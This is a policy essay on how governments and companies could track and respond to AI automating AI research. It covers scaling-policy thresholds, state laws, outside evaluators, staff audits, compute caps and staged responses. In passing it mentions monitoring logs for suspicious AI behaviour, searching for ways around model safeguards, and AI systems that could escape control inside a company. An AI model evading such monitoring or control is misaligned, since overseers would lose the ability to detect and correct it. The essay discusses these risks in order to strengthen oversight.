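At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research and keep detailed logs of all critical AI development. It would use AI to search these logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and improve its internal search for ways around their safeguards. It intends to report on all of this and have at least one outside expert review the reports.

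None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down. The policy sets out stricter standards for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, but Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. It commits to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, though it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

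Anthropic changed to this approach in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it promised to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it won't keep. The Centre also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

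Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, make the decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's extra contribution to the risk small. So the people who decide whether the company has crossed its threshold also run the company that would bear the burden.

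### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so any comparison depends on which versions it uses. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Threshold, in brief | Leading or lagging | Who decides |
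|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff | Leading, since ability comes before full use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Lagging if observed, leading if expected | The same |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | In between, since it concerns help available now | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
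| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Leading for the first part, lagging for the second | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Lagging | Internal councils |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Leading | The same |

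OpenAI's lagging test for its "Critical" threshold would give a warning much later than Anthropic's test. If progress ran at five times the normal rate for three months before OpenAI acted, 15 months' worth of normal progress would already have happened. OpenAI's "High" threshold is far lower, and the "automated research intern" that the company reported in September 2026 sounds close to it. But at "High" the framework calls mainly for stronger security, whereas at "Critical" it calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards.

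Google DeepMind tries to get an earlier warning by running tests with alert levels set below its thresholds. This is sensible, but it works only if the tests measure the right ability. Anthropic's tests of autonomous work stopped being useful for early warning once most had saturated.

All three companies make the final decision themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish many figures on automation without setting levels that would trigger limits. Readers can track Claude's share of Anthropic's research work as it rises from 26%, but Anthropic has not published a percentage at which it would have to act.

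### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and it protects certain employees who raise concerns. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries come closest to covering automated research, but the law does not require companies to measure how much AI speeds up their work. Toner and colleagues conclude that SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice reveal little about AI R&D automation.

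New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A 72-hour deadline is useful for an event such as the theft of a model. But research speeds up gradually, so a company could probably double its pace of research without having an incident to report.

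The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards will probably determine whether the auditors look at research automation. Adding a requirement to track a few shared measures of it would take little extra work.

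Companies use their best models in research before releasing them, so laws that apply only at release also miss this earlier use. Toner and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU.

### Confidential reports to governments

Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give the government detailed, sensitive data and the public a more general account. In the United States, companies already share some information voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with them on testing. The government could also require reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over industry for national security.

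The workshop behind that report chose a few measures that seemed valuable and feasible to collect now, including how quickly training methods are improving and what researchers think AI is contributing. Companies could also report the gap between the models they use internally and those they have released.

Another of its suggestions would help track AI's research judgement. A company could report how much computing power it gives to experiments designed mainly by AI, compared with those designed mainly by people. Experiments are expensive, so a company that gave most of its computing power to AI-designed experiments would show considerable trust in AI's judgement. This would be stronger evidence than a survey, but it would come only after AI's judgement had improved.

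Compulsory reporting could make companies share less information informally. Workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to do this, but under a strict law, company lawyers might gain more say over what staff tell officials. The required measures could also go out of date. A short list of compulsory measures that an agency could revise each year would limit both problems. Officials could still ask informally about everything else.

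Sarma and colleagues describe a collective action problem. Each company may hesitate to track automation well if its rivals don't, because the results could attract regulation or bad publicity. A shared format would reduce that disadvantage and let governments compare companies. It would also already be in place if they later needed to coordinate a response.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments may not be able to interpret the figures they receive, and companies choose how to present them. Outside evaluators with access to staff and records can check what the figures mean and how companies present them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so this kind of access is possible at several competing companies.

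Outside review has already led to changes. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then updated its review to account for revisions it expected Anthropic to make.

The terms of an outside review matter a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions, but a less favourable review might never have been published. METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its models in October 2026, according to a Reuters story that Brinsa lists.

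Anthropic's policy now rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, and reviewers may criticise its redactions as long as they don't reveal confidential information. These are good rules, but Anthropic can change them. A law could guarantee evaluators access at every large developer and fund them through a shared levy, so that no company could threaten their income.

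Bodkin and colleagues would give embedded auditors a more specific job. An auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The researchers would need to understand its design and the code's behavior thoroughly, and the results well. They wouldn't have to explain what happens inside the trained model, since researchers in general can't.

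If the staff could not explain their work, the company would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that relied on it until they could. After repeated failures, the whole team's right to release anything would be suspended. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

The proposal's main advantage is that its trigger doesn't depend on a forecast. It acts on a harm that auditors can observe directly: people no longer understand what they are building. A sample would be enough to find a widespread problem. If staff did not understand 10% of the work, 29 random audits would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

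It would also make one of Anthropic's statements easier to check. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic told investors it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became possible. But staff might rehearse for audits, and people can understand an experiment well and still be wrong about whether it is safe.

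### Protection for staff who report

Employees may notice a change in research before any measurement shows it. But most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and letting AI run a research programme that nobody understands is not illegal. Toner and colleagues therefore recommend protections specifically for staff at leading AI companies, which SB 53 has begun to provide.

Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and its policy bans agreements that would stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns. These practices make it harder for the company to mislead the public, because many employees would know and could speak up. A law should also give staff a secure official channel for reporting confidential evidence, since publishing it could help competitors.

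These protections cost little, but a government shouldn't rely on them for timely warnings. People may stay silent because they like their colleagues, own shares, or are unsure what they have seen.

### Limits on computing power and internal use

Bodkin and colleagues mention two proposals by Lifland and colleagues to limit AI research itself. One would cap the computing power companies may use for AI capabilities research. The other would require companies to wait before using a new model for AI R&D.

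Cotra's formula for software progress gives a rough idea of how strict a cap on computing power for experiments would need to be. If labour and computing power matter equally, halving that computing power would slow software progress by about 29%, and a government would have to cut it to a tenth to cancel a tenfold increase in labour. Cutting it to about a third would be enough if computing power has twice the weight of labour, but the cut would have to be to a hundredth if labour has twice the weight of computing power.

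A cap would therefore be most effective where experiments are the main limit on progress. Unlike a limit on capability, it would not require anyone to measure research judgement. But the same chips can run experiments, train models and serve customers, so inspectors would need detailed records to tell whether a company had merely relabelled its work.

A delay would weaken the feedback loop between models and research. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive, a gain of nine times their unaided output, and this gain doubles every five months, as in the AI Futures Project's August model. A five-month delay would halve the gain to 4.5, leaving researchers 5.5 times as productive. It would also give evaluators five months to test each model before it could influence its successor. However, competitors outside the agreement would get a large advantage. Staff would also have to do without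 the best available tool for finding security flaws, unless the rule exempted safety work.

### A coordinated slowdown

Anthropic argues that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. A company that is three months ahead and pauses for six would end up three months behind. The pause would make its own models safer but would do little to reduce the risk from other companies' models.

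Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Bodkin and colleagues report that his proposals include capability checkpoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to mean that it will host embedded evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. A company with that business plan would find it difficult to slow down voluntarily.

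An agreement would remove some of this pressure, but each company would need to know that the others were complying. Measured progress alone would be a poor basis for such an agreement. Different analyses of Anthropic's scores put its acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9 times, so inspectors could not reliably tell whether a company had stayed below a limit of 1.5 times. They could more easily check how many chips a company uses for training and which models its researchers can access.

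Foreign developers would also have to join, or the participating countries would need a way to monitor them. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider gathering intelligence on AI R&D automation abroad, and note that chip controls could slow competitors. Both measures could make rivals less willing to negotiate.

### The case for waiting

Trade secrets are a serious objection to disclosure. Revealing them could hurt a company commercially and, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's assessment, could help other companies speed up too. Confidential reports reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a government can leak or lose data. Officials should therefore ask for results, such as how much progress has accelerated, before they ask for methods.

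False alarms would be common. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous automation is near, and an alarm would sound 90% of the time if it is near and 20% of the time if it isn't. After an alarm, the probability that it is near would be only 53%. A government that imposed severe limits after every alarm would often be wrong, and companies and voters might ignore the next warning. If a second, independent and equally reliable alarm also sounded, the probability would rise to 84%.

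Companies could also game a measure once it triggered rules. If a rule used Anthropic's automation index to limit AI-led work, for example, a company could stay below the limit by having engineers split up tasks that AI could have handled whole. One researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues also said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Regulators could use several measures and let auditors choose the samples, but these steps would make the rules less predictable.

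Some researchers think there will be plenty of time to respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies spread slowly because people and organisations take time to adopt them. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe shared Tadepalli's view that an AI system that excels at AI research may still lack the data to do well in other fields. They added that it may need long trial and error there. That could leave time for policy after AI research is automated.

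This argument is persuasive for effects on most jobs and industries. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories or willing customers, and for AI systems that escape control inside the company that built them. A delay would help governments only if they knew it had begun. If a company automated its research in secret, much of the delay could pass before anyone outside started to prepare.

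### Responding in stages

Since single alarms are unreliable and preparation takes time, governments should match how burdensome each measure is to the strength of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete triggers in advance. For example, they suggest that planners stop assuming long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If Anthropic's index kept rising as in the earlier bell-curve example, Claude would lead half of the company's measured work by about the end of October 2026.

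The stages below combine that approach with the measures discussed above. The exact levels are open to argument.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| None needed | Confidential reports, access for evaluators, protection for staff, and draft emergency rules |
| One company reports, or an evaluator finds, that AI has about doubled its pace or soon will | Monthly reports, stronger security against theft, and audits of whether staff understand AI's work |
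| Two independent signs of further acceleration, at more than one company | Temporary caps on research computing power, and a delay before new models do AI research |
| AI makes most research decisions, and evaluators can't show that people remain in control | A coordinated halt to further automation until they can |

Anthropic's statement of 10 November already meets the condition for the second stage. The third stage would need evidence from outside Anthropic, such as a second acceleration at OpenAI, because several figures from Anthropic could share the same error. Temporary limits should expire after perhaps six months unless evaluators find that the reasons for them still hold, so that a false alarm doesn't lead to a permanent restriction.

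The last stage depends on human control as well as AI capability. A halt might do more harm than good if AI chose most experiments but people could still understand and stop its work. If they could not, it would be hard to justify waiting for a better measure of research judgement.
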